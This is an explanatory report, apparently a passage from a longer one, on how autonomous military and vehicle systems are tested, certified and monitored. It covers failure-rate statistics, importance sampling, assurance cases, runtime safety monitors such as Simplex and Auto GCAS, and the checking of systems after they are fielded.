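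Chen and Weng use simulators but don't count the simulated results as evidence. For each possible failure rate, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets against that rate before every live trial. To test a rate of 2%, for example, a failure could multiply the gambler's money by 5.9 and a success by 0.9. If the true rate is 2%, these bets break even on average, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. Two failures in the first seven trials would take the gambler past 20 dollars, so the testers would rule out 2%.

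The simulators only help to decide how much to bet. If they guide the bets badly, the gambler loses money and the testers can rule out fewer rates, but the 95% guarantee still holds. It also holds if the testers check after every trial and stop whenever they like. In experiments, this approach produced ranges about 52% narrower than existing methods did, and about 32% narrower with 30 or fewer trials.

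### Making rare failures common

When testers deliberately over-represent dangerous encounters, they can still recover the true failure rate by importance sampling, which gives each run a weight:

estimated rate = (sum of the weights of all runs that fail) / (number of runs)

weight of a run = its probability at sea / its probability in the test

Suppose another vessel turns suddenly across the patrol boat's bow in one encounter out of 1,000, and the boat collides in 20% of those cases. Testers make the turn happen in half of 1,000 simulated runs and see 100 collisions. They weight each collision by the turn's real frequency divided by its simulated frequency, which is 0.001/0.5, or 1/500. The estimated collision rate is therefore (100/500)/1,000, or one in 5,000. Plain simulation would need about 550,000 runs to be equally precise.

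The method works well only if testers know where most of the danger lies. Suppose the boat also collides in one of every 10,000 encounters without a sudden turn. The test contains only 500 such runs, so it has a 95% chance of missing this type of collision. The testers would probably still report about one in 5,000, although the true rate is now about three in 10,000. The estimate would be correct on average over many repeated tests, but the navy would run only one.

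A 2023 study by Shuo Feng and colleagues applied this idea to driverless cars by training the simulated traffic around a car to make dangerous moves. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, describe how a recent version works:

1. At each moment, the software lists what every nearby vehicle might do. It multiplies the probability of each move by the estimated chance that the move will cause a crash.
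2. It picks the vehicle with the highest total and makes its dangerous moves more likely. All the others behave normally.
3. It divides the normal probability of the chosen move by the probability used in the test.
4. At the end of the run, it multiplies these ratios together to get the weight.

The researchers used this method in the simulated laps with Autoware and estimated about one crash per 330 miles. Human drivers in the area crash about once per 333,000 miles, so Autoware's estimated rate was about 1,000 times the human rate. The test also gave Autoware the exact positions of all other vehicles, so it would probably have done no better with its own sensors.

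The simulated traffic was checked against Michigan crash records. It had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in reality. This match is weaker support for the simulation than it seems, because the frequency of simulated drivers' mistakes had been adjusted until the crashes matched real statistics. It also does not show that people would react to a driverless car as they do to other drivers.

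The comparison with human drivers also depends on the benchmark. *TeraSim* (2025), an earlier paper on the same simulation platform, put Autoware's crash rate at about 2,000 times the human rate. That paper estimated a higher crash rate for Autoware, but more of the difference between the two papers' ratios came from its lower figure for human drivers, 1.86 crashes per million miles.

Importance sampling and related searches have also been used on commercial software. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), two such methods found rare failures in an autonomous truck system where ordinary random simulation had found none. This shows that the failures exist, but estimating how often they would occur on the road requires valid weights.

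### Can simulation replace live tests?

In the guidebook, the Department of Defense describes simulation as "offering a solution to address all operational conditions and edge cases". It also advises testers to use simulation alongside live tests, not instead of them.

Simulation cannot cover all conditions. Engineers can simulate only what they have thought to model, so a simulator without tow cables cannot show the boat hitting one. There are also more combinations of conditions than any navy could run. The department acknowledges part of the problem, listing inaccurate assumptions, a shortage of good data and too much reliance on simulated results among the method's limitations.

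Simulation can cover conditions that are too dangerous to stage. For example, a navy testing an autonomous boat cannot send it at full speed towards a swimmer. It can use a floating dummy, run slower passes with real vessels, and check the simulator against both. The simulated result for a swimmer at full speed is then an extrapolation from those tests. It may be the best evidence available, but the navy has no direct measurement of its error.

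The advice not to replace live tests has much stronger support. Without its 50 sea trials, the navy would have reported a 2% failure rate with a tiny margin of error, although the best estimate is four times that. All the correction methods described here need live results, and even the driving simulator with a correlation above 0.9 needed real drives to establish that correlation.

A simulated failure can still be useful without a live trial, because engineers can often check its cause directly. In one of Liu and colleagues' simulated laps, another vehicle edged into a roundabout, and Autoware planned a new path but then got stuck. The researchers reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it. If the navy's planner froze in simulation, the navy could likewise report the fault and have it fixed. But if the planner completes the simulated encounter safely, there is no fault to trace,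 and the navy still has to find out whether the simulator made the encounter too easy.

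## Combining test results into an assurance case

The navy now has pairwise trials, a count of ordinary encounters and simulator results for its patrol boat, and each provides evidence on a different question. The Department of Defense concludes in its guidebook that no single test method can produce enough evidence to justify confidence in an autonomous system.

It therefore calls for testers to combine the results of all the methods into one argument that an official can use to certify the system. Testers have to state what each result supports and why, because a proof about the planning algorithm, a count of near misses and a set of interviews with operators have no common unit and can't be averaged.

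Without that step, two reviews can both miss a problem. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen in the Department of Defense. Security testers look for familiar software vulnerabilities, and a safety board checks that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Neither considers an image that an enemy has altered to make the robot move dangerously. On the patrol boat, this might be a pattern painted on a hull that the camera software reads as open water, so the boat could pass both reviews and still steer into the hull.

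### From the top claim to the test results

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects claims about a system to the evidence for them. When the claims are about safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the boat avoids swimmers". Evidence is a record that establishes relevant facts, such as a trial report. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

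Kapusta and colleagues give every AI system the same top claim: within its defined scope, it will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, throughout its life. Nobody can test a claim that broad, so engineers break it down until each part is specific enough for a test result to support it. Suppose the navy's top claim is that the patrol boat is safe enough around other vessels and swimmers to enter service within its operating envelope. A small case for it might rest on four narrower claims:

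| Claim | Evidence | Assumption that links them |
|---|---|---|
| The trials included the conditions that matter | Hazard analysis, 24 pairwise sea trials, log of unscripted harbour patrols | No important factor is missing, and no dangerous combination needs more than two factors |
| In ordinary traffic, the boat collides in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters | Log of 2,995 encounters without a collision | Encounters were independent and typical of service, and the testers would have noticed any collision |
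| The boat turns or stops in time for a swimmer | Simulated runs at full speed, slower sea trials with a floating dummy | The simulator is still accurate at full speed, where nobody has checked it |
| The boat that enters service is the one the navy tested | Records of the hull, sensors and software version | The records are correct, and nobody changes the boat without retesting it |

The case also needs an argument that the four claims together are enough to support the top claim. The second puts an upper bound on the collision rate in ordinary traffic, the first and third cover dangers that might not arise in 2,995 ordinary encounters, and the fourth justifies applying the results to the boat in service. But a reader could accept all four and still reject the top claim, because none of them covers an enemy jamming the satellite signal. The navy would have to add a fifth claim with its own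 tests, or exclude jamming from the operating envelope.

Writing down the assumptions also shows where more testing would help most. Here the assumption in the first row, that testing combinations of two factors is enough, looks weakest. It is little more than a guess for the boat's camera software, so the navy might learn more from testing combinations of three than from another thousand ordinary encounters. If the boat carries a validated monitor that overrides unsafe commands, the department accepts weaker evidence about the rest of the software.

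A defeater is a specific doubt about a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence. One defeater for the first claim is that no trial included a vessel under tow. The navy could run such a trial or keep the boat out of waters where tugs work. If it does neither, the doubt stays in the case for the fielding authority to see.

### Adding up the evidence with Bayes' rule

Some engineers want the case to produce a number as well. Conservative Bayesian inference used Bayes' rule to draw a conclusion from one long trial, and the same rule can combine several different tests:

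odds after the tests = odds before the tests × likelihood ratio of each result

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is if the boat meets its requirement than if it does not. Suppose the navy starts with even odds that the boat meets its requirement, and the boat then passes three tests. A boat that meets the requirement always passes, and one that doesn't meet it passes each test 20% of the time, so each pass has a likelihood ratio of 5. The odds become 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 to 1, which is a confidence of 125/126, or 99.2%.

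Multiplying the ratios assumes that the tests are independent once it is settled whether the boat is good or bad. Now suppose all three tests run on one simulator, and there is a 10% chance that it has a flaw that makes every boat pass. A bad boat can then pass all three tests in two ways. Either the simulator is flawed, or it is sound and the boat gets lucky three times:

probability that a bad boat passes all three = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.2³ = 0.107

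A good boat is still certain to pass all three tests, so at even prior odds the confidence is 1/(1 + 0.107), or 90.3%. The navy's doubt has grown about twelvefold, from 0.8% to 9.7%, although the boat passed the same three tests.

Further tests on the same simulator barely help, because they cannot reveal the flaw:

| Evidence | Confidence that the boat meets its requirement |
|---|---|
| Three passes on the shared simulator | 90.3% |
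| Four passes on the shared simulator | 90.8% |
| Any number of passes on the shared simulator | Less than 90.9% |
| Three passes on the shared simulator and one equally demanding test at sea | 97.9% |
| Three passes on three simulators, each with its own separate 10% chance of the flaw | 97.9% |
| Three passes on the shared simulator, after a boat known to be bad has failed on it | 99.2% |

The improvement in the last row is probably the easiest to make. The navy could put a deliberate fault in the boat's planner and run it through the simulator. If the boat failed even once, that would prove that the simulator does not pass every boat. It would not rule out subtler flaws in the simulator, such as missing only the faults that involve fog.

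A perfect record can even lower confidence in the boat. If a good boat passes each valid test only 95% of the time, confidence is 89% after three passes but falls to 63% after 50 in a row, because even a good boat should have failed two or three times by then. The unbroken run suggests that the simulator is flawed, in which case the results provide no evidence about the boat.

Besides a simulator, tests may share a list of conditions, a sensor calibration or a rule for scoring a late turn. Engineers usually draw an assurance case as a tree, with the top claim at the root and evidence at the tips. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2026) point out in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* that a tree does not show how a single factor can undermine several branches. In the navy's case, an oversight in the hazard analysis would weaken the first claim, and probably the third too, because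 the same analysts would have chosen the simulated runs. The navy could keep a separate list of assumptions and note every claim that depends on each one.

### How far to trust a confidence figure

The 90.3% also depends on the even prior odds, which are an assumption. If the engineers thought beforehand that the boat had a 10% chance of meeting the requirement, the same three passes on the shared simulator would raise that to 51%. The 10% chance of a flawed simulator and the 20% pass rate for bad boats are also estimates, and the navy would rarely have good data for either.

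Larger assurance cases need many more such numbers, and researchers have proposed ways to combine them. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve of these proposals for NASA. They took each proposal's own worked example, changed it slightly and checked whether the answer still made sense. For nine of the twelve, they found a case where it did not. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for the exercise.

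One technique rates the evidence on each hazard and combines the ratings into a score for the claim that the system is safe. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards and good evidence on each, and the score was 0.80 out of 1. When they made the evidence on one hazard almost worthless, the score fell only to 0.77, still acceptable under the technique, because the good evidence on the other hazards masked the gap. They then relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, and the score dropped to 0.08, although neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed.

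Another technique had the opposite problem, and its result hardly changed when the evidence became much weaker. When Graydon and Holloway cut the confidence that engineers had found all the hazards from 99.9% to 0.1%, the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. They concluded that nobody should rely on these techniques to decide whether to field a critical system until better evidence supports them. The Department of Defense also lists calculating overall confidence among the difficulties of assurance cases.

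The patrol boat calculation is still useful for choosing the next test. With a 10% prior, a fourth pass on the simulator would raise the confidence from 51% to 52%, while a pass at sea would raise it to 84%. The sea trial is the better choice at either prior. It is much harder to decide whether 90.3% is enough to field the boat, because that figure could easily have been 51% with a different prior.

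### The safety case that missed a fire

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, which its original manufacturers had finished the year before.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the Nimrod's safety case had left 40% of the risks open or poorly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The safety case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the part of the fuselage where the fire started. The crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base did not help write it, and very few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. Haddon-Cave restated the findings in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety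 Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017).

The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A long record is evidence of safety, but the aircraft had aged and the air force had been flying it much harder since the late 1990s, so the early years were weaker evidence of the risk in 2005. According to another passage, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

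Haddon-Cave found the same habits in other military safety cases. Their writers set out to argue that a system was safe, when they should have asked how it might be unsafe. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes and to discount evidence against it. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson raised it as an objection to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who develop safety case methods at the University of York, accept in *Safety Cases* (2020) that the risk is credible.

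Leveson also made the stronger claim, quoted in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. This is weak evidence that safety cases do harm, since offshore drilling is dangerous under any kind of regulation.

The bias can enter before anyone writes the case. In *A controlled experiment on time pressure and confirmation bias*, 42 graduate students designed tests for software. They wrote significantly more tests to confirm that it met its specification than tests that might show it did not. If the navy's testers do the same, the evidence will favour the boat even if someone later assembles it fairly.

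### Arguing against the boat

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when properly used. He recommended that the armed services write their own, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and keep them short. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" to remind people that their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. In December 2009, he reported that the government had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

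Other responses to the bias try to build disagreement into the case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes that engineers search systematically for defeaters and record each one with its answer, much as they already log hazards. They can also write a countercase, an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. For the patrol boat, a second team would argue that the boat is not safe enough to enter service, starting with the missing tow cables and the unchecked simulator, and the first team would have to answer. The software company BlackBerry QNX has traditionally prepared two arguments for its products, partly because a common notation for drawing safety cases has few ways to express doubt.

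A countercase plausibly helps, but the nearest experimental evidence is mixed. In a study by MITRE, a US research organisation, participants gave more weight to evidence that agreed with what they already believed. A procedure that made them consider competing hypotheses reduced this bias, but only among those with no professional experience of analysis. The study did not involve assurance cases, but if the result applies to them, a countercase might be least helpful to the experienced engineers who usually write them.

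Independent review is another safeguard. Under the criteria in *LLMs as Judges* (2025), reviewers trace each claim to its evidence, look for circular arguments, and then try to defeat the argument as a whole. In practice, reviewers often skip the last step. Haddon-Cave cites testimony to the Ladbroke Grove rail crash inquiry that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. *Assurance 2.0* adds that outside reviewers usually arrive late, when changing the design is expensive.

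Structured methods give authors and reviewers a set of questions to start from. For systems with machine learning, the Department of Defense recommends AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Its six stages cover the scope of the case, the safety requirements for the learned component, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment, and each stage has its own argument and evidence. For the patrol boat's camera software, the data stage would require the navy to show that its training images include enough wooden hulls in fog. A test of average accuracy might not reveal a shortage of these images.

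A companion method called SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole system. It starts with the operating context and the hazardous situations that could arise there, and includes the question of what the system does when it leaves that context. Neither method can be used to judge whether the navy's answers are good enough, but both make a missing answer easy to see.

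Developers seldom publish a complete assurance case. One public case covers the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an experimental emergency braking system for cars. Markus Borg and colleagues in Sweden followed AMLAS to build the case and released it with the software in 2022. They kept the operating envelope very small. The evidence included requirements for the detector, a description of its synthetic training images, test results for the detector, and tests of the complete braking system in a simulator. SMIRK also has a component that rejects images too unlike the detector's training data. Because the system ran only in simulation, almost all the test evidence depended on one simulator, the same weakness that cut the navy's confidence from 99.2% to 90.3%. The case is a good example of how to lay out the argument, but it could not justify using SMIRK in a real car.

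### Do assurance cases lead to better decisions?

Habli and colleagues looked for evidence that safety cases work and found very little. The main review on the subject relied on published literature and interviews, and reports from large projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". They see this as a reason for doubt but not as proof that safety cases fail, because most other safety methods have not been properly evaluated either. Such evaluation is difficult because accidents are rare, companies keep their safety cases confidential, and no company wants to pay for the same assurance work twice.

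*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports interviews with nine practitioners and safety experts. They found safety cases helpful for explaining safety arguments to colleagues in other fields, but complained of poor tools, weak links to the rest of the engineering process and a shortage of experienced staff. Nine interviews can show what users value, but not whether their systems became safer. Users can be satisfied with a flawed safety case, as the people who signed off the Nimrod's presumably were.

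Two other studies, which Graydon and Holloway describe, come closer to testing judgement. In the first, Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to rate, on a five-point scale, how strongly a conclusion followed from its premises. When the same student rated the same argument twice, the two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points. Cyra and Górski's formula for combining confidence differed from the students' ratings by about as much, which is encouraging, but they had used the same students' answers to set it up. The students' inconsistency matters more for the navy, because a small difference between the ratings of two boats' assurance cases means little if one reviewer's rating can change by a full point between readings.

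In the second study, Nair and colleagues presented another technique to 21 safety experts and asked whether it would make assessments of evidence more accurate. Thirteen agreed and eight were neutral, but nobody checked these predictions against real assessments.

None of these studies compared the decisions of reviewers given an assurance case with those of reviewers given the same evidence without one. Habli and colleagues outline a broader comparison for aircraft software, between using a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log, and the documents that the usual software standard requires. Researchers would check how well engineers understood the ways software could contribute to hazards, then count safety incidents caused by software over five years of operation.

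They suggest that the value of a more rigorous argument may depend on the system. It might make very little difference for conventional wheel-braking software, but it might prevent incidents with software that taxis an uncrewed aircraft by itself, because engineers have less experience of what can go wrong. They also suggest that too much rigour could backfire, since a case written in formal mathematics would be harder for the people involved to discuss and could hide the doubts that are hardest to formalise.

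## Runtime assurance and validation after fielding

However good the patrol boat's assurance case is, the navy will field the boat with faults that nobody has found. It can limit the harm with runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches the boat and overrides the planner when the boat is about to break a safety limit. The navy also needs continuing validation, which means repeatedly checking that the old test results still apply to the boat and the waters it works in.

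### A simple controller guards a complex one

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. Dutle, Muñoz and Crespo (2024) define it as an arrangement in which a trusted controller takes over when an untrusted one violates a safety property. On the patrol boat it would have four parts:

- The complex controller is the course planner with its learned perception. It performs well on average, but nobody can check everything it might do.
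- The backup is a short program that turns the boat hard away from danger. It could never complete a patrol, but engineers can analyse it thoroughly.
- The monitor calculates once a second whether the backup could still get the boat clear.
- The switch sends the planner's commands to the rudder until the monitor detects a problem, and then sends the backup's commands instead.

The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed, so engineers work backwards from what the backup needs. Suppose the hard turn takes 10 seconds, the monitor may be a second late in checking, the switch takes another second, and the measured distance can be 30 metres too long. If another vessel is closing at 20 metres per second, the safety boundary is

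20 × (10 + 1 + 1) + 30 = 270 metres

The planner normally starts its turn at 400 metres, so the monitor should seldom interfere. The switch also needs a rule for returning control to the planner. If it returned control at 271 metres, the planner might steer straight back across the boundary, and control would keep switching between the two controllers. The navy could make the switch wait until the other vessel is 500 metres away.

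Aircraft designers can follow ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which combines the same parts and adds an input manager to check the data that the monitor receives. In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, Brat and Pai (2023) recommend to regulators that the whole arrangement be simpler than the system it guards, and that engineers verify that the backup can keep the system safe starting from any state in which the monitor might activate it. This is difficult for a boat in traffic, because a sharp turn away from one vessel can put it in front of another.

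### The F-16 that pulls itself up

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) works in much the same way, but guards a human pilot instead of a planner. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not respond to a warning, the system rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at 5 g and hands back control. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student pilot who passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet before Auto GCAS recovered it.

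Flight tests of the system ended in 2010, after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the zero-failure calculation, the chance of a failed recovery is below about 1 in 560 if the recoveries were independent. If all the recoveries on a flight would have had the same outcome, there were only 103 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 1 in 35.

The system's designers had three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last, although it is the system's purpose. Pilots fly low deliberately and would probably override a system that kept pulling them up.

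Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page with parts written in 2019, credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The laboratory says that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground causes three-quarters of all F-16 deaths, and that the system can prevent 98% of these. The saves are strong evidence that the system works, but they cannot confirm the 98% figure because neither count includes the crashes the system failed to prevent.

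A similar gap in the data had delayed the system for years. According to Shapiro, the Air Force halted the programme in the 1990s based on an analysis of accident data. Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician who reviewed the programme in 2003, found that the analysis had not accounted for flying hours. After adding them, he concluded that most deaths in fighters occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated. That finding helped win approval for the system. The US Navy will now begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

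Preventing collisions would be harder for the patrol boat's monitor than preventing an aircraft from hitting the ground. The Air Force can map the ground in advance, and a climb is nearly always the right response. Other vessels move, so their future positions can't be mapped, and no single manoeuvre is safe in every encounter.

### How much evidence can a monitor replace?

The Department of Defense says in its guidebook on autonomous systems that "the strength of evidence required for certification is relaxed" when a system has a validated monitor. Testers can then focus on showing that the autonomy stays within agreed risk tolerances, because the monitor will step in when it does not. ASTM similarly offers runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for a complex function.

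Brat and Pai would keep every obligation to assure the guarded system. The whole system has to be safe, including the monitor, and the monitor and the guarded system may interact in hazardous ways. Their disagreement with the ASTM standard is limited, since under the standard designers also should not use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed function.

Suppose the patrol boat's planner makes a dangerous error in 1 of 100 encounters, and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of those errors. If the misses are independent of what caused the error, the boat is in danger in

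0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 encounters

Now suppose a tenth of the errors come from a sensor fault that also affects the monitor, which therefore misses all of them:

0.01 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.00109, or about 1 in 900 encounters

The danger is 11 times as great, although the planner is no worse and the monitor still catches 99% of the other errors. Even if the monitor caught all of those other errors, the rate would still be 1 in 1,000.

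The boat's slow image processing is a fault of this kind. If the monitor uses the same tracks as the planner, and they are four seconds old, a vessel that appears to be 270 metres away is really 190 metres away. The backup needs 200 metres to turn, so it starts too late. This is why Brat and Pai recommend that conditions that make the main system fail should not affect the monitor. The navy could give the monitor its own radar, but a second radar of the same type would also miss wooden hulls in choppy water.

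The reduction in trials also depends on independence. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 encounter in 10,000 is dangerous, the navy would need 29,956 encounters without a dangerous one. With a monitor, it could try to show separately that the planner errs in fewer than 1 in 100 encounters and that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100 errors. Each would take 299 trials without a failure, or 598 in all. But testers would have to create most of the 299 errors artificially, for example by feeding the rudder a bad command, and such errors may have no cause in common with the monitor's failures. If they waited for 299 errors to occur naturally, at one per 100 encounters, they would need about 29,900 encounters, nearly as many as the direct test.

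The guidebook's claim is therefore right only when engineers have good separate evidence that the monitor does not share the planner's weaknesses. They can get some of this evidence by analysing the design and by deliberately breaking each shared sensor, clock and power supply in tests.

Adding a monitor also creates more to test. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that adding a monitor produces a system of systems with extra ways to fail. Testers have to verify that the monitor can detect in real time when the main model should not be trusted, that the system switches promptly to the backup and back, and that the backup performs adequately. If the backup is a person, they also have to check for fatigue, inattention and slow responses. The patrol boat's operator would make a poor backup because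 the radio link to shore drops out.

Unnecessary interventions also carry a risk. If the monitor takes over in 2% of encounters that the planner was handling correctly, about two-thirds of its interventions are unnecessary. If one in 200 of those unnecessary hard turns causes a collision, they cause about one collision per 10,000 encounters, as many as the dangerous cases that an independent monitor would miss.

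### What a monitor can check

A monitor works best when the boat can measure the quantity being monitored, engineers can write down a limit for it, and a backup can restore safety. Distance, speed, water depth, remaining fuel and the edge of the patrol area all qualify. So does the planner's timing, since a simple clock can detect a late command. A monitor can also check whether an input lies outside the range of the training data, or whether a small change to the input would sharply change the output. The Department of Defense notes that engineers may need results from developmental tests to build such checks.

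A simple runtime monitor cannot check whether a system has judged intent soundly. No sensor measures whether a fishing boat is about to turn, or whether a man waving from a dinghy is in trouble or just friendly. A monitor that judged such things would need perception and reasoning much like the planner's, and would be just as hard to verify. The Department of Defense says that monitors can guard against decisions that violate rules of engagement. That is plausible for a rule such as "do not fire inside this area", but much less so for one that depends on telling a combatant from a civilian.

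Engineers can sometimes avoid the question of intent by assuming the worst. The monitor could treat every vessel as if it might turn towards the boat at any moment. A ferry moving at 8 metres per second could be anywhere within 96 metres after 12 seconds, so the boat would have to stay at least that far away. This would make the boat safer, but it could never pass a ferry in the middle of the harbour's 150-metre channel, where the navy most wants to use it.

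### Three ways for old evidence to expire

A monitor limits the harm from some errors, but it does not keep the test results up to date. Those can stop applying for three reasons, each of which calls for a different check:

| What changes | Example | Evidence now in doubt | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | Engineers retrain the camera software | Tests of the previous version | Rerun old tests on the new version |
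| The environment | A new wind farm adds radar clutter | Tests in the old conditions | Compare results in service with those from the trials |
| The system, by learning in use | The boat adjusts its own planner at sea | Everything since the last check | Test saved copies regularly, and restore an earlier one if necessary |

A change of mission counts as a change of environment. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. Aircrews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. An autonomous boat given a new mission has no crew to work out new techniques, so that task falls largely to testers.

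### Regression testing and drift

In regression testing, testers repeat old tests on a new version to find out whether a change has broken anything. The total number of failures can fall even when the change has caused new ones. Suppose the patrol boat's old software failed in 60 of 5,000 simulated encounters, and the new version fails in 40. If only 15 of those 40 are old failures, the other 25 are encounters that the boat used to pass. Engineers need to examine those 25 before they release the update, because they may share a cause that matters more at sea than in the simulator.

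Engineers can reduce the number of tests through code isolation, which separates safety-critical software from the rest. The Department of Defense recommends full testing for changes to critical code and a much shorter test for changes elsewhere. For this to work, changes elsewhere must not affect how the critical software runs. For example, if the software that draws the operator's map runs on the same processor as the tracker, an update to the map software could slow the tracker down.

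Regression tests cover only the conditions in the old tests, so the navy also needs to detect drift, a gradual change in the inputs or in how well the boat handles them. Suppose the boat turned late in 5% of encounters during its trials, and reviewers now score 100 encounters from service every week. They could raise an alarm whenever the boat turns late in ten or more of them. If the true rate is still 5%, this would cause a false alarm in about 3% of weeks, or once or twice a year. If the true rate has doubled to 10%, it would raise an alarm in 55% of weeks, so reviewers would usually notice the change within two weeks.

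Collisions are too rare to reveal drift, so the navy has to rely on more frequent events such as late turns, near misses and interventions by the monitor. Brat and Pai recommend recording the monitor's data partly to provide early warnings. Errors that the monitor misses do not appear in its log, so a steady count of interventions does not prove that the system is safe.

Some checks need no reviewers. Software can compare wave heights, radar clutter and image brightness with those in the trials, and report when they differ. A difference doesn't necessarily mean the boat is performing worse, because it may cope well with unfamiliar weather. Its performance may also decline while these measurements stay the same, for example if local fishermen learn that it always gives way and start cutting across its bow.

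### Systems that learn in use

The Department of Defense describes test results for a system that learns in use as only a snapshot. In its example, a ground vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and teaches itself to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be barely noticeable until the vehicle reaches a muddy road. Continued learning can also cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning replaces nearly all of the system's original training. The system is especially likely to forget how to handle rare situations, because months of quiet patrols give it no practice in them.

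A fleet makes this harder. If ten identical boats each log 400 encounters without a collision, the navy can pool all 4,000 and conclude with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below about 1 in 1,300. If each boat has learned something different, the navy can't pool the encounters and can conclude only, at the same confidence, that each boat's rate is below about 1 in 134.

The simplest remedy is to stop the boats from learning at sea. They would send their data ashore, where engineers would retrain one version, test it and release it to the whole fleet. The software would then change only with each release, so ordinary regression testing would apply. However, the boats would adapt more slowly. The department points out that an enemy may be able to exploit a system that does not adapt, and a month between updates could be too long against such an enemy.

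### Testing after acceptance, and a failure found too late

The Department of Defense expects autonomous systems to need testing after acceptance, because complete testing before fielding is often impossible and many of the worst failures are very rare. It recommends continuous monitoring, regular trials in realistic scenarios, and red teams that try to make the fielded system fail. This work requires staff and money for as long as the system is in service, and may disrupt operations. For example, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports that the squadron that tested Auto GCAS before installation went on to test fixes for problems found in the field.

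The Patriot air defence system shows what can happen when a finding from the field is passed on too slowly. Its designers expected it to shoot at aircraft and to move often, running for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf War of 1991, the US Army used it against much faster Scud missiles, and some batteries ran for days. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 1992 that a rounding error in the computer's clock had caused one failure. The error grew for as long as the system ran. The radar's search area for an incoming missile was off by 55 metres after eight hours and by 687 metres after 100 hours.

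Israeli crews found the problem by recording data, and on 11 February they told the US Army that accuracy fell after eight hours of running. American commanders also had recorders but had decided not to use them, fearing that the recorders would shut the system down. The Army wrote a software correction, and on 21 February it warned its units about "very long run times" without specifying a length. Four days later, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia that had been running for over 100 hours failed to engage a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software arrived the next day. Restarting the computer, which took a minute or two, would have cleared the error.

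Field data had revealed the fault two weeks before the attack, but the crews at Dhahran had no specific limit on running time to follow, such as a restart every eight hours.

### Widening permission one task at a time

Under task-based certification, an authority permits a system to do the tasks for which it has enough evidence and withholds the rest. The Department of Defense compares this with the way people gain qualifications as they train. The patrol boat might progress like this:

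1. It crosses open water by day, with an operator watching.
2. It does the same at night.
3. It patrols the harbour entrance, but asks for approval before it passes a ferry.
4. It patrols the harbour entrance alone.

The navy gets a useful boat early, and operating it at each step shows which faults occur in real use. But a thousand daytime encounters without a fault are weak evidence of how the boat will perform at night, so each step still needs its own trials.

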